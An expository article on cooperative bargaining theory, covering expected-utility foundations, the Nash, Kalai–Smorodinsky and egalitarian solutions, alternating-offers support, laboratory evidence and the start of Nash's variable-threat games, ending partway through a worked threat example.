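# Cooperative bargaining solutions and how an agent's goals change the outcome of threat games

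## The bargaining problem and the role of utility functions

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain from an agreement, more than one agreement is possible, and they disagree about which is best. An employer and a union face this problem when they negotiate wages, as do two countries negotiating terms of trade. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies which agreement such parties will reach, or ought to reach. Its central concept is the bargaining solution, a rule that selects one agreement based on the utility each party would get from each possible agreement and from a breakdown of the talks. Utility is a number that represents a party's own preferences, so a party with different preferences would often end up with a different agreement.

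The simplest case is the division of one unit of some good, which the parties may keep only if they agree how to share it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, treat this as the archetype of all bargaining, but point out that the description does little to determine how the unit will be divided. Each party wants more, but that is equally true of two millionaires, two paupers, or one of each, so it cannot explain why any of these pairs would choose one division over another. For years economists explained the outcome by a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, thought that the outcome would depend on psychological traits outside the model.

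Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, broke with this view. He assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each able to compare accurately his desires for various things and fully informed of the other's tastes. These are strong idealisations, and the last fails if a party can misreport its goals, but they simplify the problem because equally skilled parties can differ only in their preferences. Since everyone ranks shares of a good in the same order, the theory needs more information than a ranking provides, and Nash obtained it from preferences over gambles.

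### Utility from choices between lotteries

The method comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, with an earlier version by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with an example of three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure how far Bangkok is above Amsterdam, we offer you a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, and we adjust the odds until you are indifferent. If you are indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

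The same test works for shares of a good. We can ask a party which guaranteed share it likes as much as an even chance of getting the whole unit or nothing. One party may answer "half" and another "a quarter". Both want as much as they can get, but their utility functions differ. The function u(x) = x fits the first answer, and u(x) = √x fits the second, because √(1/4) = 1/2.

Such numbers exist only for a party whose preferences are orderly enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave four conditions:

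- Completeness: the party can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it likes B at least as much as A, this stays so when we mix each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

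They proved that a party meets all four if and only if there is a utility function for which the party always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

People often violate the fourth condition. In an example due to the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the shared 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the riskier one. No utility function of this kind fits their choices, so the rules of bargaining theory cannot be applied to them. Everything below assumes that the parties meet the conditions.

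### Why caring twice as much about everything changes nothing

The choice of 0 and 1 for Amsterdam and Cardiff was arbitrary. With 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way from the lower value to the higher. In general, if u describes a party's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, because both functions lead to the same choices between lotteries. The constant b moves the zero and a changes the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

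So under this theory, a party that "cares twice as much about everything" has the same goals as before. Its utilities and expected utilities all double, and it makes the same choices.

Unlike rescaling, a change in how much a party cares about one thing relative to another can change its choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and walking dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of the three outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The middle outcome has moved from halfway up the scale to a third of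 the way up, so the second set of numbers is not a rescaling of the first.

Because a and b can be chosen freely for each party, each party's unit is arbitrary, and the choices the parties make don't reveal whether a gain of 1 to one is larger or smaller than a gain of 1 to the other. Two travellers might make identical choices between holidays even though one has always longed to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. A rule that compares the two parties' gains directly, as the egalitarian solution does, therefore needs some outside basis for its units, which Nash wanted his rule to avoid.

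### The feasible set, the utility frontier and the disagreement point

Each agreement open to the two parties gives a pair of utilities, which can be plotted as a point on a graph with party 1's utility on the horizontal axis and party 2's on the vertical. These points make up the feasible set. Osborne's lecture slides *ECO2030* (2018) give the standard definition of a bargaining problem as a feasible set together with one point in it, the disagreement point, which represents the parties' utilities if they reach no agreement. The set must be closed, bounded and convex, and at least one agreement must be better for both parties than disagreement.

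Convexity means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. Lotteries guarantee this, because parties who can agree on A or on B can also agree to toss a coin between the two. Since expected utility is an average, the coin toss gives the point halfway along the line from A to B, and other odds give the other points on the line.

The utility frontier is the outer edge of the feasible set, where neither party can gain unless the other loses. If the parties settle on a point inside it, one of them could have gained without the other losing.

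Nash set the disagreement point at zero for both parties, which is possible because b can be chosen freely. In his 1950 model, neither party can affect the other without the other's consent, so disagreement means that nothing happens. If a party can harm the other when talks fail, the parties try to influence the disagreement point through threats.

Even without threats, the disagreement point must be chosen with care. A buyer who can walk away to another seller has an outside option. Two inventors whom a rival may beat to the market face a risk of breakdown. Osborne argues that the disagreement point should hold the payoffs from breakdown, not those from outside options. This is because, as Binmore and colleagues report, in models where the parties take turns making offers, an outside option makes no difference unless it is worth more to a party than the bargain that party would otherwise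 have struck.

### The division example

Much of what follows uses an example in which two parties divide one unit. Party 1 gets a share x and has utility √x. Party 2 gets the rest and has utility 1 − x. If they fail to agree, both get utility 0.

Since u₁ = √x, we have x = u₁², so the frontier is u₂ = 1 − u₁². The curve starts at (0, 1), where party 2 gets everything. It is almost flat there, so giving party 1 one hundredth of the good raises its utility from 0 to 0.1 and lowers party 2's by only 0.01. The curve then steepens until it reaches (1, 0), where party 1 gets everything. An equal division of the good lies at about (0.71, 0.5).

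The frontier bows outward because party 1 is risk-averse. A party is risk-averse if it prefers a certain amount to any gamble with the same average, which is equivalent to having a concave utility function, one that flattens out as the amount grows. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli described the idea in 1738. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper may not, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. In the division example, a coin toss for the whole unit gives each party an expected utility of 0.5. Party 1 gets the same utility from a guaranteed quarter of the unit, which leaves party 2 with 0.75. If party 1's utility were simply x, the frontier would be the straight line u₂ = 1 − u₁, and the coin toss would be as good as an equal split.

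Risk aversion can matter only if a party can receive an amount between nothing and the whole unit. If the unit were a single indivisible object, the parties could agree only on who gets it or on a lottery for it. Party 1 with utility √x would then be indistinguishable from party 1 with utility x, because the two functions have the same values at 0 and 1. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) points this out as a consequence of one of its conditions, under which preferences over unavailable options should not affect the agreement.

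De Clippel also complains more generally that moving from agreements to utility pairs throws information away. In one of his problems, two risk-neutral people, whose utility is simply the money they get, share $4. In another, one person can get up to $16 and has utility √m for m dollars, while the other can get at most $4 and is risk-neutral. Plotted in utilities, with lotteries allowed, both problems give the same triangle. In the first problem, $2 each looks like the natural agreement, and it is the midpoint of the triangle's long side. A rule that uses only the triangle and picks this midpoint in the first problem must also pick it in the second, where it means $4 for the person with utility √m and $2 for the risk-neutral person, or a lottery that each likes just as much. De Clippel claims only that there is no straightforward argument for this outcome, not that it is wrong. His warning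 about the whole approach is fair, but researchers have mostly accepted this loss of information.

### Transferable utility

Many models of bargaining and threats also assume transferable utility, meaning that the parties can pass utility to each other one for one, usually as money. The frontier is then a straight line. Nash noted that this assumption is a reasonable approximation when utility is roughly linear in money over the sums at stake, and that his solution then gives both bargainers the same money profit.

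In the division example, utility is not transferable, even though the parties can freely transfer the good. When party 2 has nearly all of the good, giving some to party 1 raises party 1's utility by far more than it lowers party 2's, and the reverse holds when party 1 has nearly all of it.

Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that transferable utility is equivalent to utility that is linear in money for games with three or more players, but not for games with two. Another of de Clippel's problems gives a two-player example in which utility is transferable but not linear in money. Two people share $4. The first likes risk and has utility m²/4 for m dollars, and the second is risk-averse, with utilities 0, 7/4, 3, 15/4 and 4 for zero to four dollars. However they split the money in whole dollars, their utilities add up to 4, because the first person's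 taste for risk exactly offsets the second's dislike of it.

### Rules and negotiations

There are two ways to get from a bargaining problem to an agreement, and Nash (1950) presents both in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. The axiomatic approach is to list general properties that a good rule for picking an agreement should have and look for the rules that have them all, without modeling the haggling. The strategic approach is to model the haggling as a game of offers and counter-offers and work out what rational players would do in it.

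A bargaining solution belongs to the first approach. A Nash equilibrium, which belongs to the second, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash also proposed a bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, and the shared name often causes confusion.

The demand game shows how Nash equilibrium differs from a bargaining solution. Both parties name a share at the same time. If the demands fit within the unit, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. Suppose party 1 demands 0.9 and party 2 demands 0.1. Party 2 can't gain by asking for more, because the demands would then exceed the unit, and it would get less by asking for less. The same goes for party 1, so this is a Nash equilibrium. So is every other division that uses up the unit, including 0.1 for party 1 and 0.9 for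 party 2. Equilibrium alone therefore doesn't determine how the parties divide the unit, whereas a bargaining solution selects a division by construction.

The two approaches lead to the same solution in richer games. In one such game, the parties take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is a small chance that the talks break down for good. If we count only equilibria in which no party relies on a threat it would not want to carry out, the agreement converges to the Nash solution as the chance of breakdown shrinks towards zero. Binmore and colleagues take results of this kind as a reason to use the Nash solution as a prediction. They add that their theory has little bearing on what a just agreement would be, or on how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

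### Three ways in which a party's goals can change

Because rescaling a utility function has no effect, a real change of goals has to alter the function's shape or what it depends on. A change of shape is a change in curvature. Party 1 in the division example might become less averse to risk, so that its utility function changes from √x to x. It still wants only a larger share, but the frontier straightens.

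The second is a change in relative weights, which requires that the parties bargain over more than one thing. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can barter nine objects but have no money, and each values a bundle at the sum of his values for its parts.

| Object | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
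| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If all of Bill's utilities doubled, his gain would be 24, but the trade and Jack's gain would not change. Suppose instead that Bill valued the ball at 10. The old trade would then gain him only 4. If he kept the ball, Jack kept the toy and they traded the rest as before, Bill would gain 10 and Jack would still gain 5, so the old trade would no longer be on the frontier.

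The third kind is a new concern, where a party comes to care about something it used to ignore, such as what the other party gets. Expected utility theory allows this because it doesn't require preferences to be selfish. Suppose party 1 in the division example starts to resent party 2's share, so that its utility becomes √x − ½(1 − x). Before the change, party 1 valued both "party 2 takes everything" and "nobody gets anything" at 0. Now it values the first at −½ and the second still at 0, and it would rather have no agreement than accept a share below about 0.17.

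## How the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions pick an agreement

If the disagreement utilities are d₁ and d₂, the Nash solution maximises the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement would. In the division example both disagreement utilities are 0, so the solution is the share x that maximises √x · (1 − x). The slope of this function is zero when 1 − x = 2x, so party 1 gets a third of the unit and party 2 gets two thirds. Their utilities are then about 0.577 and 0.667. Kıbrıs (2008) gets the same numbers in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, using the example of a country negotiating its tariff on European goods while joining the European Union.

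When the product of the two parties' utilities is at its largest, a small move along the frontier that adds 1% to one party's gain takes 1% from the other's. An equal division of the unit doesn't maximize the product, because party 1 could give up 1% of its utility there and party 2 would gain about 2%. Since percentages don't depend on units, the Nash solution picks the same agreement however we scale the two utilities.

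### Nash's four axioms

Nash reached the product indirectly. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and then proved that only one rule meets them all. In the form that later writers use, there are four:

- Efficiency: the rule never picks an agreement if another would make one party better off and the other no worse off.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, both parties get the same utility.
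- Invariance to utility units: if we replace a party's utility u by au + b, with a positive, the rule still picks the same physical agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks some agreement from a large set, and we remove other agreements but keep that one and the disagreement point, the rule still picks it.

Efficiency assumes that rational parties won't pass up a shared gain. Invariance follows from the utility theory of the previous section, since u and au + b describe the same preferences. For Nash, symmetry expresses equal bargaining skill. Without it, the other axioms leave a family of solutions that maximize weighted products, (u₁ − d₁)^p (u₂ − d₂)^(1−p), where p represents party 1's bargaining power. Party 1's share in the division example is then p/(2 − p), so party 1 needs p = 2/3 to get half the unit.

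Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that when two people with the same utility function split a pie, efficiency and symmetry alone give an equal split. The other two axioms matter when the frontier is asymmetric, as it is in the division example.

Independence is the disputed axiom. Nash defended it by arguing that if two people regard one agreement as fair when many are possible, they should also be willing to promise each other not to try for certain others. That promise leaves them with a smaller problem, which the same agreement should still settle. Narahari (2012) notes in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* that the axiom also holds for any arbitrator who, for a given disagreement point, ranks all agreements on one scale of social gain and picks the highest available.

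### Why only the product satisfies them

The product rule meets all four axioms. Rescaling a party's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Removing other agreements doesn't change that either. Only one agreement can have the largest product because the feasible set is convex: if two agreements tied, a coin toss between them would have a higher product than either. Showing that no other rule meets the axioms is harder. To prove it, Nash takes an arbitrary problem, finds the agreement with the largest product, and shows that the axioms rule out every other agreement.

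1. Rescale. Set each party's disagreement utility to 0 and divide its utilities by its gain at the product-maximising agreement. That agreement is now the point (1, 1). In the division example we multiply party 1's utility by √3 and party 2's by 3/2. With v₁ and v₂ for the new utilities, the frontier becomes v₂ = 3/2 − v₁²/2.
2. Draw the tangent line v₁ + v₂ = 2 through (1, 1). No feasible point lies above it. Suppose one did, at (a, b) with a + b > 2. The parties could then agree on a lottery that yields (a, b) with a small probability ε and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected utilities would be 1 + ε(a + b − 2) + ε²(a − 1)(b − 1). For a small enough ε the last term is negligible and the product exceeds 1, which is impossible because 1 was the maximum. In the division example the frontier runs below the line by exactly (v₁ − 1)²/2, so the two touch only at (1, 1).
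3. Apply symmetry. Draw a square that has one side on the tangent line, is symmetric about the diagonal v₁ = v₂, and is large enough to enclose the whole feasible set. Treat this square as a bargaining problem in its own right. By symmetry its solution lies on the diagonal, and by efficiency it lies on the outer edge, so it is (1, 1).
4. Apply independence. The actual feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1). Cutting the square down to the actual set removes only agreements that the rule did not pick, so the rule must pick (1, 1) here as well.
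5. Undo the rescaling. By invariance, the rule picks the product-maximising agreement of the original problem.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. The square represents an imaginary problem in which the parties can transfer utility one for one along the outer edge, and few people would dispute its solution. Independence extends that solution to the real problem, where the parties may have no similar options. The only feature of the real frontier that affects the result is where it touches the line.

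### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Under the Nash solution, adding a possible deal can make one party worse off even when it improves what that party could get. Suppose two parties can choose among three deals, which give them utilities of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75), or any lottery over these, and that disagreement gives both 0. The Nash solution is the third deal. If a fourth deal worth (1, 0.7) becomes available, the Nash solution moves to it, and party 2 drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Yet for any utility party 1 gets, the most party 2 can get is now at least as high as before, and usually higher. For example, a lottery with an 80% chance of the new deal and a 20% chance of party 2's favourite would give (0.8, 0.76), which both prefer to the third deal.

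A defender of Nash can reply that the new deal raises party 1's gain by a third and lowers party 2's by only a fifteenth. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, instead replaced independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when the feasible set grows but the most the other party could gain stays the same.

Their solution is the frontier agreement at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Let m₁ be the highest utility party 1 can get from an agreement that party 2 would not refuse outright, and define m₂ likewise. The rule then picks the frontier point where

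(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

To find the solution, we draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point (m₁, m₂), which the parties usually cannot reach. The solution is the point where this line crosses the frontier. With the three deals above, both parties get 0.75, and adding the fourth deal raises both to about 0.77. Like the Nash solution, this rule guarantees each party at least half of its largest possible gain, a property called midpoint domination.

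In the division example, the most either party could get is the whole unit, which is worth 1 to each, so the rule solves √x = 1 − x. Party 1 gets a share of 0.382, more than the third it gets under Nash, and both parties have a utility of 0.618. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the Nash solution tends to react more strongly to one party's bargaining advantage.

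Kıbrıs's uniqueness proof starts from a smaller problem and expands it, the reverse of Nash's approach. Utilities are first rescaled so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), as they already are in the division example. The candidate solution has equal coordinates, which are (0.618, 0.618) in the example. The smaller problem is the four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 1). This figure is symmetric, so a rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must pick the candidate. The real feasible set contains the figure and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity neither party may get less in the real problem. Because the candidate is on the real frontier, neither can get more without the other getting less, so the rule must pick it again.

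### The egalitarian solution and the utilitarian sum

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, instead allowed the rule to compare one party's utility gains with the other's. His proportional rules fix the ratio between the two gains in advance. With equal weights, the result is the egalitarian solution, the frontier agreement at which u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂. In the division example, it coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because both parties' largest gains are 1 in the units given.

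Because it compares the parties' gains, the egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity, meaning that no party loses when the feasible set grows, whatever shape the growth takes. The uniqueness proof sets the disagreement point at zero and uses a square with opposite corners at zero and the point of equal gains. Symmetry and efficiency require the solution for the square to be its far corner. The real feasible set contains the square, so strong monotonicity guarantees both parties at least as much in the real problem, and the corner is already on the frontier. Some feasible sets have a flat or vertical edge along which one party can gain without the other losing. The egalitarian solution may miss that gain, so Kalai's result uses a weaker efficiency axiom, which rules out only agreements that both parties could improve on.

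The egalitarian solution depends on the scale of each party's utilities. Doubling party 1's utilities changes none of its choices, but it cuts party 1's share under this solution from 0.382 to 0.172.

The utilitarian sum, which picks the agreement with the highest u₁ + u₂, has the same weakness in a more extreme form. In the division example it gives party 1 a quarter of the unit, because up to that point a slightly larger share adds more to party 1's utility than it takes from party 2's. If party 1's utilities are doubled, it gives party 1 everything. The rule also ignores the disagreement point, so it can give a party less than it would get with no agreement. When utility can be transferred one for one, every agreement on the frontier has the same sum, so the rule doesn't choose among them. It seems unlikely to predict what self-interested parties would agree to, though an arbitrator who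 could reliably compare utilities might still want it.

Narahari connects these two rules to familiar arguments. A party appeals to equal gains when it asks for a concession because it is conceding more itself. It appeals to the greatest total when it asks because the concession would help it more than it would hurt the other party. The two rules usually recommend different agreements, but for some choice of units they recommend the same one, which is the Nash solution. The rescaling in Nash's proof gives those units, because at (1, 1) both parties gain 1 and no feasible point has a sum above 2.

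If utility is transferable without limit, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each party its disagreement utility plus half of the surplus. The choice among them therefore matters only when the frontier bends or limits on transfers cut it short.

### Capping party 1's share at a half

Now suppose a law forbids party 1 from taking more than half of the unit. All four rules already gave party 1 less than half, so the law removes only agreements that none of them picked.

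| Rule | Party 1's share | Share with the cap | Invariant to units? | Independence? | Monotonicity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.382 | 0.268 | yes | no | individual only |
| Egalitarian | 0.382 | 0.382 | no | yes | strong |
| Utilitarian sum | 1/4 | 1/4 | no | yes | no |

Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes. Party 1's largest possible gain has fallen from 1 to √½, or about 0.707, so the rule now solves √x/0.707 = 1 − x, and party 1's share falls to 0.268. Party 1 can fairly object that it never expected more than half, so losing that option shouldn't reduce its share by almost a third.

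Party 2 can reply that the old division would give party 1 87% of its largest possible gain and party 2 only 62%, while the new division gives each of them 73%. This reply is stronger when the cap is lower. With a cap of 0.34, the Nash solution still gives party 1 a third of the unit, which is 99% of its largest possible gain, while party 2 gets two thirds of its largest possible gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would reduce party 1's share to 0.21.

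The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also has a problem when the original cap is lifted. Party 2's utility falls from 0.732 to 0.618, even though lifting the cap adds agreements and removes none. The Kalai–Smorodinsky axiom permits this because party 1's best possible outcome has improved, but anyone who objected to party 2's loss in the example of the four deals may well object here. The egalitarian solution avoids both problems, but only for people who accept the units in which it compares the parties' gains.

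So the appeal of independence depends on what the rule is for. An arbitrator may reasonably treat each party's best hope as part of its claim. But to predict what the parties will agree to on their own, we need a model of the bargaining to tell whether an option that nobody expects to get can influence it.

### Strategic support for the Nash solution

In the demand game from the previous section, the parties name their demands simultaneously, and every division that uses up the unit is a Nash equilibrium. Nash removed this indeterminacy by making the parties slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible. Let s₁ and s₂ be the utilities they demand, with disagreement at 0, and let h(s₁, s₂) be the probability that the demands are compatible. This probability is 1 well inside the frontier, 0 well outside it, and falls smoothly in between.

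Party 1 then chooses s₁ to maximise s₁ × h. A higher demand raises what it gets if the talks succeed but lowers h, the probability that they do. At its best demand these effects balance, so raising the demand by 1% would lower the probability by 1%. The same holds for party 2. Moving from these demands along a line of constant probability, a 1% increase for one party therefore requires a 1% decrease for the other, which is the condition for the product s₁ × s₂ to be largest on that line. As the uncertainty vanishes, the zone in which h falls from 1 to 0 closes in on the frontier, and the demands converge to the Nash solution. In the only other equilibria, the talks fail because both parties demand so much that neither could make them succeed by lowering its own demand alone.

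Suppose two parties, each with utility linear in their share, demand 0.9 and 0.1. The risk of failure rises by about the same amount whichever party asks for another 0.01. But the extra 0.01 adds 10% to the second party's payoff and only about 1% to the first's, so the second party has more reason to ask for it. The second party also has less to lose if they fail to agree.

Rasmusen models this intuition with two players who each choose a level of toughness, t₁ and t₂. Player 1's share is t₁/(t₁ + t₂), and the talks fail with probability (t₁ + t₂)/12. In the unique equilibrium, both choose 3, so the talks fail half the time and otherwise end in an equal split. With other failure functions, breakdown can be arbitrarily rare and the split is still equal. Because the players are identical, we can't use this result to distinguish the Nash solution from its rivals, though Rasmusen adds that a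 more risk-averse player would get less.

The best-known support comes from the game in which the parties take turns making offers. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed it in 1982 with a cost of delay in place of a risk of breakdown: each round of delay multiplies the value of the unit by δ, a number slightly below 1. Suppose that utility is linear and that whoever proposes can secure a share s. A party that refuses an offer will be the proposer in the next round, which is worth δs to it today. So the current proposer offers exactly δs and keeps 1 − δs. That remainder must itself equal s, which gives

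s = 1/(1 + δ) for the proposer and δ/(1 + δ) for the other party.

With δ = 0.9 the shares are about 0.526 and 0.474. As δ approaches 1 and delay takes less away from the value of an agreement, both shares approach a half. Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which no party relies on a refusal it would not want to carry out.

The same reasoning solves the division example if we read 1 − δ as the chance that a refusal ends the talks for good. Let x be party 1's share when it proposes and y its share when party 2 does. Each proposal must leave the other party just willing to accept, so √y = δ√x and 1 − x = δ(1 − y). Solving these gives x = 1/(1 + δ + δ²). With δ = 0.9, party 1 gets 0.369 if it proposes first and 0.299 if party 2 does. As δ approaches 1, both shares approach one third, the Nash solution. This happens because the product of the two utilities is the same at both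 proposals, so the share that maximizes the product lies between them, and both proposals approach it as they approach each other.

A cap of one half would not change this calculation once δ is near 1, because nobody proposes anything close to the cap. Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore describes this kind of bargaining reasonably well.

This support for the Nash solution has limits, because the parties split the unit equally only if delay reduces its value at the same rate for both. If the value falls by 1% a round for party 1 and 2% for party 2, party 1 gets about two thirds when it proposes first, even though both lose very little by waiting. Other procedures also lead to other solutions. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) cites an arbitration procedure by Walter Bossert and Guofu Tan in which the only Nash equilibrium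 is for both parties to aim for the egalitarian solution, and Kıbrıs mentions a game by Hervé Moulin that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Still, alternating offers need no arbitrator and resemble ordinary haggling, so the Nash solution has stronger support where nobody supervises the talks.

Kıbrıs also reports a result by Eric van Damme in which each party names the bargaining rule it wants to use. If the two rules pick different agreements, the feasible set shrinks so that neither party can get more than its own rule gave it, and the rules are applied again to what is left. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's. Party 1 in the division example would therefore name Nash's rule too, even though it would prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

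### What people agree to in the laboratory

All these models assume parties who calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) tested what people do when nobody imposes a procedure. They recruited 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo and paired them anonymously for up to 12 rounds. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could chat and make proposals freely. The hens laid eggs, which the participants sold for real money. Between rounds, the researchers varied how many eggs each side's hens laid, how many hens each side kept if the talks failed, and whether one side paid tax on high earnings.

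Pairs reached agreement 86% of the time, and 99% of the agreements used up all the hens. When the two sides were identical, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally. When one side's hens laid two eggs instead of one, the most common agreement was 50 hens for that side and 100 for the other, which gave both the same amount of money. A rule that is invariant to units would still give each side 75 hens, because doubling a side's money per hen only changes its units.

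Participants held on to equality even when it cost them money. In one treatment, the favoured side would earn 180 and the other side 30 if the talks failed. The Nash solution gives them 210 and 45. An equal division of money gives each 100, which is 80 less than the favoured side would have earned without a deal. Yet just over half of the agreements in that treatment left someone worse off than no deal. When talks did fail, it was usually because the side with the weaker fallback refused to take less than its partner.

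Across all treatments, equal division of money was the most frequent agreement. The deal-me-out rule fit best on average. It divides the money equally unless that leaves someone worse off than disagreement, in which case that person gets the disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. The egalitarian solution came second, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted poorly.

One treatment resembles the cap in the division example. The two sides were identical, except that one paid a 66% tax on anything it earned above half of the total. The tax lowers that side's best possible outcome, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula gives it about 66 hens. Nearly all pairs still agreed on 75 each. Navarro and Veszteg count results like this in favour of independence, but an equal split is so obvious in this case that people may have chosen it without weighing any alternatives.

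A more basic difficulty with these results is that the researchers measured money, whereas the axioms are about utility. If participants dislike earning more or less than their partner, their utility isn't their own money, and doubling one side's eggs does more than change the units of that side's utility. The results are inconsistent with the Nash solution if participants care only about their own earnings and value them in proportion to the amount, but the solution might still fit if we knew what participants really wanted.

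Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2023), in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, ran a sharper test of the Nash solution against Kalai's proportional rule. A buyer and a seller had two minutes to agree on a quantity of a good and a payment in tokens, using only numerical proposals. For each of three limits on the buyer's tokens, the researchers ran five sessions of ten students over 30 rounds. With 315 tokens the limit didn't bind, both rules predicted an equal split of the surplus, and buyers got 50%. With 30 tokens, a seller who wants a bigger gain can only produce less, which reduces the buyer's gain by much more than it raises the seller's. This makes the frontier lopsided, so the two rules predict different splits.

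| Buyer's tokens | Buyer's share: Nash | Buyer's share: Kalai, equal weights | Buyer's share: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The quantities traded also fit the egalitarian solution better than the Nash solution. With 30 tokens, the Nash solution predicts trades of 1.24 units and the egalitarian solution predicts 0.625. The students traded 0.67 on average, giving up a good part of the possible surplus to keep the gains equal.

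*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* wrongly cites this experiment as evidence that people prefer something close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Duffy and colleagues left that solution out because it changes with the token limit much as Nash's does. With their numbers, it would give a buyer with 30 tokens about three quarters of the surplus. Their design can't distinguish the egalitarian solution from deal-me-out, since both parties got nothing if they disagreed.

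Bargainers don't always choose an equal allocation. Duffy and colleagues describe an experiment by Fabio Galeotti and others in which pairs used chat to choose among two or three fixed allocations. When an equal allocation had a lower total than an unequal one, a substantial proportion of participants chose the one with the higher total.

The experiments also measured how much the disagreement point affects the agreement. With transferable utility, the Nash solution gives a party an extra half unit for each unit added to its disagreement payoff. Navarro and Veszteg found an effect of only about 0.1, rising to around 0.3 in the most lopsided treatments, and report an estimate of about 0.35 from earlier work. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, call this a recurring puzzle of bargaining experiments. Against people like the participants,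 a party that improved its disagreement payoff, or worsened its opponent's, would gain less than the Nash solution implies.

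## Games in which the parties choose their threats before bargaining

Parties to a dispute can often change the disagreement point by deciding what they will do to each other if the talks fail. In *Credible Threats in Negotiations*, Houba and Bolt count any action that negotiators can take outside the negotiating room as a threat. Their examples are a union that announces a strike and a country that announces a trade war. A party that makes such a threat may be hurt by carrying it out, but announcing it can still improve its outcome, because the Nash solution favours whichever party would suffer less from disagreement.

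Nash added threats to his theory in 1953, in the published version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. His variable-threat game runs in this order:

1. Each party commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The parties choose independently, and a threat may be a lottery over several actions.
2. The two threats together fix the disagreement point, which is the pair of utilities the parties would get if both carried out their threats.
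3. The Nash solution picks the agreement for that disagreement point.
4. Each party gets its utility from the agreement. Since both parties can foresee this, each chooses its threat for the effect it will have on the agreement.

In the harm example, two parties can divide 10 units of money if they agree, and each party's utility is the money it ends up with. If the talks fail, neither gets any of the 10, but party 1 can pay 1 to make party 2 lose 4. Party 2 has no threat.

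If party 1 makes no threat, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each party gets 5. If party 1 commits to the harm, the disagreement point is (−1, −4), and an agreement is worth 15 more in total than disagreement. Each party gets half of that on top of its disagreement payoff, so the agreement is (6.5, 3.5). The threat moves 1.5 from party 2 to party 1, although party 1 never carries it out.

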